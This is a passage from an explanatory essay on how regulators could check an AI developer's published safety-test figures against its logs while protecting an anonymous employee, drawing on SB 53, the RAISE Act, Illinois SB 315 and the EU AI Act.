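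The developer is an unusually well-informed intruder. Someone who tries to identify a person from a published table rarely has the underlying data, but the developer has all the logs and lacks only the employee's name. It may also have a record of who opened which file in the weeks before the complaint. The checker therefore has to count the people the developer could plausibly suspect, who may be far fewer than those who had permission to see the logs.

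The request for the logs can reveal who the employee is before there is any finding. If the regulator asks only for one test from one week in March, the developer will know roughly what the complaint was about. The regulator could instead ask for the logs of every test in the risk report. That would take longer and expose more of the developer's secrets, but would hide which test prompted the request.

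Routine audits would conceal a complaint even better, because an auditor who came every year wouldn't need a complaint as a reason to look. The Census Bureau treats the fact that someone is in a dataset as confidential, and a regulator should treat the existence of a complaint the same way.

If only four people knew about the missing runs, no wording will protect the employee completely. The regulator should explain this before it acts, so that the employee can decide whether to go on. An employee who goes on has to rely on laws against retaliation, which may compensate them for losing their job but can't restore their anonymity.

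### What the laws provide

California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53) bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their most advanced models, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. Only the state's attorney general can seek a penalty, which can be up to $1 million per violation.

The Act lets developers redact the documents it requires them to publish in order to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. As far as those concerns allow, developers must describe the nature of each redaction and the reason for it. They must also keep the unredacted information for five years, which helps an investigator who wants to see what was redacted. It may not help in the invented case, because the developer left out the 300 runs instead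 of redacting them, so readers had no sign that anything was missing.

SB 53 also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, and it protects some employees who report serious dangers or violations. The protection covers staff whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A member of the testing team would probably qualify, but an engineer who came across the missing runs while repairing a database might have to rely on more general employment law.

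New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, and gives them 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. A reporting deadline doesn't let a regulator compare a published test result with the logs. Illinois's SB 315 comes closer by requiring large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. An auditor could find 300 missing runs only if the audit included the original test records, not just the company's procedures.

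The European Union's AI Act gives a regulator the most direct route to the evidence. Under Article 91, the European Commission can require the provider of a general-purpose model to supply documents and any other information the Commission needs to assess compliance. The Commission has to state the purpose of its request and set a deadline, and the provider risks a fine if it supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information.

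If that isn't enough, Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate the model directly. It can also do so to investigate serious risks across the EU, particularly after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the work, and may request access to the model, including its source code, through a technical interface or other means. Evaluators otherwise lack this legal power when a developer declines to take part.

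Article 78 requires everyone who applies the Act to protect confidential information, including trade secrets and source code. Authorities may request only strictly necessary data, must keep them secure, and must delete them once they no longer need them for the original purpose. A secure facility would fit these duties well, since the Commission could examine logs there without holding its own copy. But none of the three articles requires such a facility or the kind of output check that research environments use.

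### From a finding to a penalty

A developer that faces a fine will contest the finding. In the invented case, it might say that a software fault had spoiled the 300 runs and that its staff were right to exclude them. If that were true, the published figure of 6 in 1,200 would be correct and the employee would have misunderstood. The explanation would be much less believable if the logs showed that staff excluded the runs only after seeing the results, but it could still be true.

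The logs can prove that the numbers differ, but they may not show why. The reason matters in California, which has an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The regulator would also need the messages in which staff discussed the exclusion, and probably interviews with the people involved. Messages and interviews are much harder than a count to reduce to a checked finding, because a single quoted sentence may identify its author.

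The practical solution is for the regulator to open an investigation based on the checked finding, then use its legal powers to collect the full evidence. It could order the developer to preserve its logs, ask for an explanation and require a public correction if it has the power. If it imposed a fine, a judge or a court-appointed expert could read the transcripts in the secure facility, while the published decision gave only rounded counts and safe paraphrases.

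The developer wrote the logs and has its own copy, so it can challenge every number. The usual objection to secret evidence, that the accused can't answer it, therefore mostly doesn't apply. The main exception is the employee's evidence, which the developer may ask to see and the regulator may want to withhold. If the reviewers can prove the case from the logs alone, the regulator doesn't have to call the employee as a witness, which makes the case safer for the employee and stronger on appeal.
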